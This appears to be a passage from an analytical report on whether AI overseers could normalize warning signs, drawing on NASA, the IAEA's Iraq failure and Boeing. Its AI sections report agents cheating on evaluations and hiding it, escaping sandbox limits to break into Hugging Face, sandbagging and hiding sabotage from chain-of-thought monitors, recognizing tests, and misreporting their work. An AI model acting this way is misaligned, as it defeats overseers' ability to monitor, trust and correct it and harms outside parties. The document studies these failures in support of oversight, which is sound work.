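No published study appears to have traced an international organization through repeated warning signs and formal reviews, as Vaughan did with NASA. Scholars have applied her phrase "normalization of deviance" to the whole liberal international order, asking how the people who governed it came to disregard its critics. The closest work on a single organization concerns nuclear inspectors.

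### Three conditions that make failure more likely

Barnett and Finnemore expect every bureaucracy to be somewhat prone to rigid procedure, universal rules and normalized deviance. They name three conditions that worsen these tendencies and can also produce insulation and internal conflict.

One condition is a vague mission. A company can check its balance sheet to see whether it is succeeding, but many public bodies have no such test. Barnett and Finnemore give political science departments as an example. When a mission is broad and its supporters disagree about what it means, different parts of the organization can pursue different versions of it.

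Weak feedback makes this worse, because staff don't find out they are failing or have no reason to respond. Barnett and Finnemore cite critics who said the World Bank had a long record of failed projects but little interest in evaluating them. Another critic, Jarat Chopra, said that the UN had arranged its conferences on the lessons of its Somalia mission so that nothing damaging to its record could come out.

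Barnett and Finnemore worry about strong professionalism because professional training teaches people what to value as well as how to do their work. Economists learn to value efficiency, for instance, and soldiers learn to accept sacrifice. If most of an organization's staff have the same training, they may overlook information that their profession doesn't consider important.

Barnett and Finnemore describe the link between these mechanisms and failure as "probabilistic, not deterministic", so an organization may meet all three conditions and still do its job well. This is reasonable for something as complicated as a bureaucracy, but it makes the theory hard to test, because no single case can confirm or refute it. A test would require a comparison with unharmed organizations, which research on normalization also lacks. Barnett and Finnemore instead gave illustrations, often drawn from the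 organizations' critics, and said that more research was needed.

### Why nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's programme

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is the existing body most like the AI inspectorate that Altman has proposed. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, which the IAEA calls safeguards. In the system's first decades, states declared their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors checked that none of the material had gone missing.

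Iraq had signed the treaty, and inspectors visited it regularly. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much wider access. Iraqi officials obstructed them at first and moved equipment away from a secret enrichment site at Tarmiya. The IAEA's director general travelled to Iraq, and on 7 July the government admitted that it had been converting and enriching uranium without declaring it. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research center where inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared fuel.

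In *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, Findlay (2021) found that IAEA inspectors and their managers had once seen their job as detecting the diversion of declared material, and had thought that looking for undeclared material would be a "witch hunt". They had also assumed that no state would deliberately break its commitments by running a secret programme alongside its declared one.

#### A limited mandate

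The IAEA's comprehensive agreements covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, and allowed "special inspections" beyond the routine ones. This counts against the simplest explanation, that governments had never given the agency the job of finding secret facilities. Myron Kratzer, an American who had worked on the early safeguards, reportedly asked, "What was it about the word 'all' that people didn't get?" In 1992 the IAEA's governing board confirmed that the agency already had the right to carry out special inspections where it suspected undeclared material. The next year the agency asked North Korea for one, and North Korea refused.

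The mandate still explains part of the failure. The agency could not officially use states' intelligence, press reports or private groups' findings in its safeguards decisions, and without them it would rarely have had grounds to ask for a special inspection. From 1997 it needed a new agreement with each state, the Additional Protocol, to obtain more information and wider access.

#### Pressure from member states

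Findlay's strongest evidence of political pressure comes from the period when governments were designing the system. Rudolf Rometsch, who headed the safeguards department from 1969 to 1978, recalled that the negotiations of 1970 had produced "a sort of dogma" about fieldwork. Governments decided that looking for undeclared facilities was "out of the question", and the department designed its inspections accordingly. Findlay thinks that many states regretted how much the treaty and the agency's statute allowed. States also nominated the inspectors, so the agency did not choose them for their skill at investigation. Some safeguards staff suspected that if they found a violation, member states or the agency's leaders would try to ignore it or delay its release.

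#### Normalization

Political pressure does not explain why later staff believed that the rules themselves covered only declared material. When Laura Rockwood joined the IAEA in 1985, she was surprised that even the agency's lawyers believed this. Roger Howsley, who attended a meeting of an advisory group on safeguards, told his boss at British Nuclear Fuels that he didn't understand the limit, because nobody would divert material they had declared. His boss patted him on the head and said he would eventually understand.

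Findlay calls this process "cultural drift" and its result "cultural amnesia". Memory of the negotiations faded, and new staff took the narrower task for granted. The word "diversion", which the IAEA had taken from earlier American agreements, helped keep attention on declared material. The word fits uranium moved from a peaceful plant to a weapons plant, but not uranium that a state mines and enriches in secret. Engineers were also more comfortable measuring known material than speculating about what might be hidden.

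This is the loss of memory that Barnett and Finnemore describe, and it is clearer here than at the refugee agency. Two other parts of their account fit less well. Governments had largely settled on the narrow reading by 1970, so it did not grow out of small exceptions. There is also little sign of repeated anomalies like those NASA reviewed and accepted. Findlay writes that there were no major safeguards violations before Iraq. There was at least one public warning. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Roger Richter, an inspector who had just resigned, told a US Senate committee that safeguards could not be relied on to stop Iraq from building a bomb. But he was mainly concerned about the bombed reactor, whereas Iraq's later programme relied on enriching uranium.

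What the IAEA normalized was therefore a gap in its inspections rather than a series of warning signs. Staff took reassurance from their record, and the mathematics shows why they shouldn't have. Suppose that an inspection has a chance *d* of finding a secret programme if one exists, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the state has no such programme by

1 ÷ (1 − *d*)

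If *d*, the chance that an inspection detects an existing programme, is one half, each clean inspection doubles the odds that there is no programme, and three independent ones multiply them by eight. If inspectors only look where the state tells them to, *d* is close to zero for a programme somewhere else, and even many clean inspections leave the odds almost unchanged. Years of clean inspections in Iraq therefore provided almost no evidence about undeclared sites, whereas NASA's 24 safe flights provided at least weak evidence of safety.

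Barnett and Finnemore's three conditions fit the case unevenly. Feedback was very weak, since the agency kept out most of the information that could have contradicted its inspectors. According to Findlay, shared training in engineering also played a part. The remaining condition, a vague mission, is harder to find. The agency had a very broad aim, to contribute to international peace and security, but its inspectors had a precise daily task, which they could do well and still miss a weapons programme.

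Findlay attributes the failure to more than culture. His later book, *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (2022), devotes a separate chapter to political and organizational explanations. He describes the drift as "over-determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and reports that none of the main participants can fully explain it. Rich Hooper, who helped create the comprehensive agreements, spent about two weeks on the question in 1993 with David Fischer, a veteran of the agency, and concluded that there was no answer.

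These accounts depend heavily on what people remembered after Iraq had exposed the gap, whereas Vaughan could read what NASA's engineers had written before the accident. Most likely, governments imposed the limit through pressure, and the agency's staff later forgot that it had been a choice. Normalization helps to explain why so few people inside the agency questioned it.

#### After 1991

The IAEA changed a good deal once the gap was public. Its inspectors began to ask whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, and its analysts began to assess each state as a whole. Findlay judges that, from the outside, the department's culture now suits its mission, and he credits it with handling later cases well. But he writes that nobody knows what its staff now take for granted, because no one has surveyed them thoroughly. The agency has advised nuclear organizations in its member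 states to connect any major change to their culture, but it has not adopted a strategy of cultural change for its own safeguards.

### Are states to blame?

Many scholars of international relations would say that Barnett and Finnemore blame the wrong people. International organizations depend on states for money and permission, and states often leave them only bad options. Robert Keohane, a leading theorist of international cooperation, told Barnett and Finnemore that organizations often adopt policies out of weakness rather than by free choice. The refugee agency's case seems to support him. Governments controlled its money and intended to send refugees home with or without its help, so if it had held to its old principles, it could have lost any ability to protect them.

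Barnett and Finnemore accept that states sometimes determine what an organization does. But they argue that researchers who treat organizations as tools of states cannot discover whether organizations ever act independently, because their theory has already ruled this out. They add that states with conflicting demands may set up an organization whose structure or mission makes it prone to pathology, and its staff may then behave in ways that no state asked for.

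Barnett's article in Forced Migration Review gives the example of the refugee agency, which had favoured repatriation from its earliest years but could rarely pursue it during the Cold War. By the time governments wanted more returns, many refugees were also going home on their own, and the agency's staff had other reasons to help. Barnett concludes that the agency was not a reluctant advocate of return.

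Staff beliefs about the rule can help in weighing these explanations. People who have normalized a practice think they are following the rule, while people who yield to pressure usually know they are departing from it. The lawyers whom Rockwood met at the IAEA in 1985 fit the description of normalization, while colleagues who avoided special inspections because they expected states to object fit that of yielding to pressure.

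Michael Lipson's *Dilemmas of Global Governance* (2006) offers another explanation, organized hypocrisy, in which organizations facing incompatible demands often satisfy one with words and another with actions. In 1993 the UN Security Council declared "safe areas" in Bosnia but authorized only 7,600 troops to protect them, although its commander there had estimated that deterring attacks would take 34,000. In organized hypocrisy the written standard stays the same and declaring it relieves the pressure to act on it, whereas normalization changes the standard itself. The refugee agency may have done some of both, because it kept the phrase "voluntary repatriation" while it changed what "voluntary" meant.

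The explanations point to different remedies. If states cause the failures, changing an organization's culture will do little until governments change their demands. If culture causes them, outsiders may be able to improve it, and *Accountability and bureaucratic pathologies in international organizations* argues that greater accountability might make international bureaucracies less prone to such failures. Much would depend on who holds them to account. The refugee agency already had to satisfy the governments that funded it, and those governments wanted refugees to go home. The refugees had the most reason to object to the looser standard, but under that standard the agency no longer needed their consent.

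## Repeated warning signs in AI models and how they can become the baseline

Vaughan showed how one agency came to accept a hazard, and Barnett and Finnemore argued that international organizations are prone to the same failure. The case that a body overseeing advanced AI could follow them rests on four premises:

1. The body will repeatedly see anomalies in AI models that cause no visible disaster.
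2. Without a settled outside standard, it will judge each new anomaly against the last one it accepted.
3. Its staff will face pressure to accept anomalies.
4. Feedback from outside will be too weak to correct its mistakes.

If all four are true, the body could come to treat a result that would have alarmed its founders as ordinary. The premises depend on one another. Frequent anomalies do little damage if staff compare them with a fixed limit, and a drifting baseline matters less if outsiders soon notice the drift. Pressure and feedback depend mostly on how governments and companies set up the body, which the next section covers. AI developers and outside testers published a great deal in 2026 about the anomalies and the standards by which people judge them.

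### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters and argue that all four operate in the companies that build frontier models.

Production pressure comes from competition among a handful of companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Companies come to see a test that might delay a release as a drawback, and people who urge caution have to persuade those who want to go faster, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before Challenger's launch. Structural secrecy follows from the ordinary division of labour. Safety researchers may write up a worrying result but have no authority over the release, and the people who do may never hear of it.

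Barkett and colleagues think the erosion of independent oversight is perhaps the furthest advanced. People learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so the expertise is concentrated in the companies that do. These companies also write their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results, which Barkett and colleagues compare to the certification of the 737 MAX.

False assurance from past success affects the baseline most directly. When a company releases a model that has passed its tests and nothing goes wrong, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests were sound. Each generation released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even though the next is more capable. The industry also has no mature standard, so whatever companies currently do becomes the baseline.

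Most of this is argument rather than measurement. Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual, and they concede that organizations learning under difficult conditions might also lose safety researchers and revise their policies. The mechanisms would not all apply equally to an outside body. A government tester has no product to sell, but a run of uneventful releases could falsely reassure its staff as easily as a company's staff.

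### A limit that rises with each model

Suppose an oversight body gives every new model the same set of tasks and measures how often the model takes an action outside its permissions. The body has no fixed limit for this rate. Its staff reason that the last model did no serious harm and that tests are never exact, so they approve any model whose rate is no more than 1.5 times its predecessor's. Each new model's rate is exactly 1.5 times the previous one's.

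| Model | Rate of unauthorized actions | Highest rate the body allows | Under a fixed 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | (first model) | Passes |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | Passes |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% | Passes |
| 4 | 6.75% | 6.75% | Fails |
| 5 | 10.1% | 10.1% | Fails |

Every model passes the body's own rule, although the fifth misbehaves five times as often as the first. A fixed limit of 5% would have stopped the fourth. The highest rate that the rule allows the *n*th model is

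2% × 1.5^(*n* − 1)

and a stricter allowance only slows the climb. If the body allowed each model 1.1 times its predecessor's rate, the eleventh model would be the first above 5%. Only an allowance of exactly 1, meaning that no model may be worse than the last, stops the rate from rising. OpenAI released a new flagship model about every two months between July and November 2026. At that pace the fourth model in the table would arrive roughly six months after the first.

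Chance makes the rise harder to see. If the body runs 400 tasks, a rate of 2% means eight violations and a rate of 3% means twelve. Two models with identical tendencies could easily differ by that much, so a careful statistician might tell the staff not to read anything into it. The increase from eight violations in the first model to forty in the fifth would clearly not be due to chance, but the rule doesn't require anyone to compare those two models.

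Fixed limits also have problems. Someone has to set them before knowing much about the risk and may choose badly, as with the old one-hour rule for twin-engine airliners. A limit also means little if the tests change, or if a model behaves better during a test than afterwards. Testers ran into both difficulties in 2026.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out, more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

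| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Sol's result may not have been the first of its kind. An AI-generated news article, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, 5.7 hours under METR's standard scoring and 13 hours with the cheating counted. If those figures are right, the choice of scoring changed the result by a factor of a little over two for GPT-5.4 and at least 24 for Sol.

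The learning test compares how an organization responds to an anomaly with how a normalizing one would, and METR passes part of it. METR didn't quietly start counting cheats as successes, and it told readers that its own test of Sol had failed. To judge whether Sol was dangerous, it then relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, which may well be correct. But the trend consists of earlier models that people had already accepted, so part of the reassurance came from comparing Sol with them.

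More surprisingly, OpenAI had shared internal incidents in which Sol cheated and concealed what it had done, and METR called this a "reassuring sign". It reasoned that a company able to catch and report these fairly obvious faults would probably also catch worse ones, such as a model systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developers' aims. METR also credited OpenAI for not training Sol's written reasoning to look innocent, which might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

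An overseer who is reassured by bad behaviour seems well on the way to normalizing it. METR guarded against this by writing in advance that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. NASA's managers made no comparable commitment about the O-rings. METR's commitment came into use within three months, with the next OpenAI model.

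### What OpenAI had seen before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains a chronology of what OpenAI staff had noticed before the break-in.

In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised to communicate with one another, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 4 July heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and its security team closed off the access it had found and rebuilt the service. The cybersecurity tests then resumed. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, or did not grasp what it meant.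 By 8 July agents had set up another message board, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity with Hugging Face a day later.

This looks more like structural secrecy than a slipped standard, because one group had seen the warning sign and another made the decision without it. No official at OpenAI seems to have weighed the May observation and accepted it, so the case is closer to the O-ring erosion of 1981 than to NASA's formal acceptances from 1984 on. The July repair resembles NASA's response to early foam losses, which was to mend the tiles and leave the cause alone. NASA had years to reconsider, whereas OpenAI's agents were back within days.

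OpenAI had other signs in its own data. Its researchers later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model chiefly responsible. They found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that the training had then reinforced them. OpenAI had also reported in a July post that earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, but a new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction.

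False assurance probably influenced what OpenAI chose to monitor. The company had monitored its internal coding agents and many of its large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but not the cybersecurity tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

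The Hugging Face breach was one of many incidents. METR had collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by the leading companies' agents, which included defying what users wanted, escaping from tests and making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone overseeing these companies can expect to see such anomalies repeatedly. Nearly all of them so far have done limited harm, although the break-in had visible effects on Hugging Face.

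### GPT-6 Astra: better scores, less to see

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a written standard for one kind of warning sign, with levels called High and Critical. In July OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 at High for cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Before launching GPT-6 Astra, the company explained that a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI determined and disclosed that Astra met the Critical standard, and released the model on 3 September with stronger protections. The company didn't redefine Critical to keep Astra below it, which would have been the simplest form of normalization.

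OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", meaning that it more reliably acts as its developers and users intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would overstep its limits. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, Sol overstepped its limits in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

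The same overview reports that Astra had more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. This made Astra harder to monitor, because OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought as well as its actions. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could do badly on an evaluation on purpose (known as sandbagging) without being detected, and it could sometimes hide acts of sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that it had found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text.

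These findings affect how much the other scores mean. Let *m* be the true rate of misbehaviour and *d* the share of it that the monitors catch. The rate of flags is then

*f* = *m* × *d*

Flags can halve because misbehaviour has halved or because monitors catch half as large a share of it. If that share, *d*, had fallen from 90% to 60%, half as many flags would mean that misbehaviour had fallen by only a quarter. Nobody has published the real values of *d*, and monitors that also examine a model's actions may still catch nearly as much as before. But fewer flags combined with less revealing reasoning is close to what METR had said in June would worry it.

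Evaluation awareness raises the same doubt about the tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only while it is being tested. METR had already seen Sol reasoning a good deal about its test environment, and Apollo, an outside group that tests models for deception, found even more awareness in Astra. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo warned that Astra's good behaviour in its tests therefore revealed little about how well aligned the model was. OpenAI listed evaluation awareness among the limits on its own results and conceded that it would probably not catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

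Government tests of Astra were less favorable. By mid-August, Constellation Research had reported that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 instances of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trying attacks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* summarizes tests of Astra in simulated networks that the institute published in September. Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. With OpenAI's protective filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

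Astra respected its limits far better than Sol on OpenAI's test but much worse on the British one. This may be because the two tests put models in different situations, because Astra recognized one of the tests, or because OpenAI's efforts to train away the behaviour behind the breach did not carry over to other settings. An overseer with no agreed test could cite whichever result suited it. The British figures also rose by a factor of 4.6 in a single step, which would have broken even the lax rule in the invented example. But the institute cannot stop a release, and its results appeared after OpenAI had begun to offer the model.

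OpenAI's handling of Astra is a mixed case for the learning test. OpenAI published unwelcome findings that few outsiders could have discovered. It also extended its monitoring to every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it said required significant computing power, and it said it took the trend in monitorability seriously. But in its overview it did not name a level of monitorability below which it would hold a model back, so Astra's own result would be the only standard for the next model.

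### Pauses, and a model that OpenAI did not release

Twice in 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work because of what its models had done. Immediately after the July breach, it halted the runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

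Along with the pause, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and of all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false.

OpenAI said it acted because of the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Both reasons were safety information, and the rules became stricter at some expense, so the episode counts as learning under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose. It also resembles NASA in the years just after Challenger,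 when the accident was fresh and people paid attention.

On 20 September another model gained internet access during a training run that OpenAI meant to keep offline. According to Mint, the new monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The 30-minute rule applied to the most serious alerts and may not have covered this one. If it did, staff missed the deadline within weeks of setting it. OpenAI later went further than the rule required and stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. When it resumed on 1 October, it kept them off the live internet. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the company considered this the responsible course given "the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems, and the security of internet infrastructure".

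Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, found unknown flaws and fixed them. Organizations that have come to accept a hazard rarely look for more of it. In October, however, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, disclosed several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the groups had not verified the fixes.

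Meanwhile, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* that the model was less prone to laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorization and in how it reported its work to users. In internal tests, it had sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misdescribed what it had done. OpenAI kept the base model and planned to find the cause and retrain it with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

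When a finished product failed an internal standard shortly before a developer conference, OpenAI shelved it. This is the best evidence that AI companies don't simply accept whatever their models do. NASA, by contrast, never grounded the shuttle over an O-ring before Challenger. But Jain described OpenAI's standard without saying how strict it was, so nobody outside the company could check whether the next model met the same one.

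### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after dropping GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the safety report, quotes OpenAI's main findings at length. Read alongside the findings for earlier models, they show what OpenAI compared each model with.

| Model | Compared with | What OpenAI found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
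| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better on alignment tests; harder to monitor | Released, with monitoring of all outside tool use |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Its predecessor | Less lazy; worse at staying in scope and reporting its work | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests; more evaluation awareness; better at evading monitors in some tests; more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work | Released, with wider monitoring and tighter containment |

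Some of the faults that made GPT-6.1 fail seem to be gone, since GPT-6.2 matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of how it behaves when working on its own. But GPT-6.1 failed partly because of how it described its work to users, and GPT-6.2 was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users about obstacles. The published findings don't compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much this fault has shrunk.

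OpenAI did expand its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthen the containment of its internal training and tests, and restrict access to the versions of the model that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. It also made both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, more cautious about high-risk requests after finding that it had become easier to talk them past their safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released after judging it High for AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research. None of the GPT-5.6 models had reached that level in July.

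The baseline has been moving for monitorability. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading the monitors in some tests. The second change looks like a partial setback that extra safeguards might cover if GPT-6 Astra is the baseline, but it is the second decline in two releases if the baseline is Sol, the company's flagship four months earlier. Evaluation awareness also rose at each step. OpenAI called preserving monitorability a core goal in September and refused to ship GPT-6.1 because it regressed on scope and honesty, yet it allowed monitorability to regress twice. In the terms of the invented example, OpenAI's allowance was close to 1 for some behaviour and above 1 for monitorability.

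Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher and reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models grow more capable. He thinks the company has no plan to restore its view of the models' reasoning, and that this view will soon be of little use where it matters. His argument about the scores depends on models behaving differently when they recognize a test, and the findings he quotes do not establish that GPT-6.2 did so. He accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

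The competitive setting is less useful for the test than it might seem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But rivals were launching something in almost any month of 2026, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 just before its own conference. A researcher who matched only dates could find a competitive event near every decision, including the cautious ones.

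### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest loosening of a written commitment came from Anthropic, which had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

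Barkett and colleagues expect a normalizing company's policies to become more permissive and to give competition a growing role, and this revision did both. But the revision doesn't fit Vaughan's account of NASA, where people hardly noticed that their standard had changed. Anthropic changed its policy openly and for a stated reason, so the decision is closer to a calculated risk. The company also continued to pause some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspending its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

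The change could still contribute to normalization later. If Anthropic keeps going without adequate safeguards while a rival is level with it, an auditor who checks its conduct against its current policy will find no breach. Staff who joined after February may never have worked under the old commitment, and Barnett and Finnemore expect such turnover to help make exceptions routine.

### Is a model enough like an O-ring?

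Engineers could measure O-ring erosion to a thousandth of an inch, and they knew from the design that it should have been zero. Barkett and colleagues admit that AI failures are more diffuse, and that it's often unclear whether a strange result is an anomaly. A critic could say that without a known starting point, an organization has nothing to deviate from.

Much of the evidence of danger from AI models is hard to interpret, and an overseer who dismisses an alarming number may be correct. By Zvi Mowshowitz's account, three outside groups assessed GPT-6.2 Astra's biological skills. One found large improvements, another found a mixture of gains and losses, and a third found that it was weak at devising threats. METR's figure of more than 270 hours was mostly a product of cheating. But some behaviour does have a clear baseline. An agent told to stay offline should stay offline, and no agent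 should break into another company's systems. Poor measurement also makes it easier to gradually accept warning signs, because a bad result nearly always has a possible innocent explanation. Unlike the shuttle's rubber seals, an AI model may also behave better when it recognizes a test.

Another objection is that each AI model brings new tests and a new decision, whereas the shuttle flew with the same joint design 25 times, which let familiarity build up. Regular safety reports do give reviewers a chance to look afresh, which NASA's reviewers had only in a form that took the design for granted. But new models are not always entirely new. OpenAI planned to build further GPT-6 models on the base that had produced GPT-6.1. Also, if the shuttle's safe flights were weak evidence about the next flight of the same machine, an uneventful year with one model is even weaker evidence about its successor.

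The strongest reason to doubt that these warning signs are becoming the baseline is that they were public and alarmed people. Even NASA's chief astronaut had not known about the O-ring trouble, but anyone could read about OpenAI's agents within weeks. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days examining the breach and published a 91-page report. Platformer's writer soon saw astonished reactions. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of those investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". In the experiments on near misses, people who saw an event as a disaster that had almost happened became more careful, and OpenAI's stricter rules in August and September fit that pattern.

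Alarm can fade, as NASA's vigilance did after 1988, and four months is too short to tell whether it has faded here. People at a newly founded overseer may feel less alarm than those who lived through the summer of 2026. What the public learned also depended on OpenAI. Platformer pointed out that no law had required the company to disclose so much. METR had to submit its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI's communications and legal teams for approval. It reported that the review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. It asked readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

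## Whether an AI overseer would face the same pressures

Pressure on a company can spread to its regulator, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. An AI overseer's staff could therefore face pressure to accept anomalies, as premise 3 claims, even if the overseer is an outside body. The best reason to reject the premise is that such a body would lack NASA's incentives. NASA had a shuttle to fly and dates to meet, and schedules and budgets may have led its reviewers to accept eroded seals and falling foam. A body that only tests or licenses AI models has nothing to sell or launch, and its staff earn the same salary whether a model passes or fails.

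### How Boeing's schedule reached the FAA

The FAA, which does not build airliners, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The MAX was the newest version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed Boeing's engineering and management, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture.

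Boeing came under pressure when Airbus announced a new version of its A320. It could either design a new airliner or modify the 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper and, according to Barkett and colleagues, spared airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. But the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pitched steeply upward. Boeing later let it act more forcefully and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable.

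The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing's own employees. A company's engineers know its aircraft best, and the FAA could hardly hire enough people to repeat their work, but these engineers were paid by Boeing, which was in a hurry. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists conflicted representation among the committee's main findings, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment. When FAA engineers objected, their managers overruled them.

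The first Boeing 737 MAX crash gave the FAA about as clear feedback as a regulator can get. The FAA issued an emergency directive but let the MAX keep flying, and the second crash followed less than five months later.

The 737 MAX case has limits as evidence. House Republicans called the committee's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The investigators also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, so deception explains part of the failure. And the FAA was already delegating this work during the nine years from 2009 to 2018, when no passenger died in an accident on a US airline.

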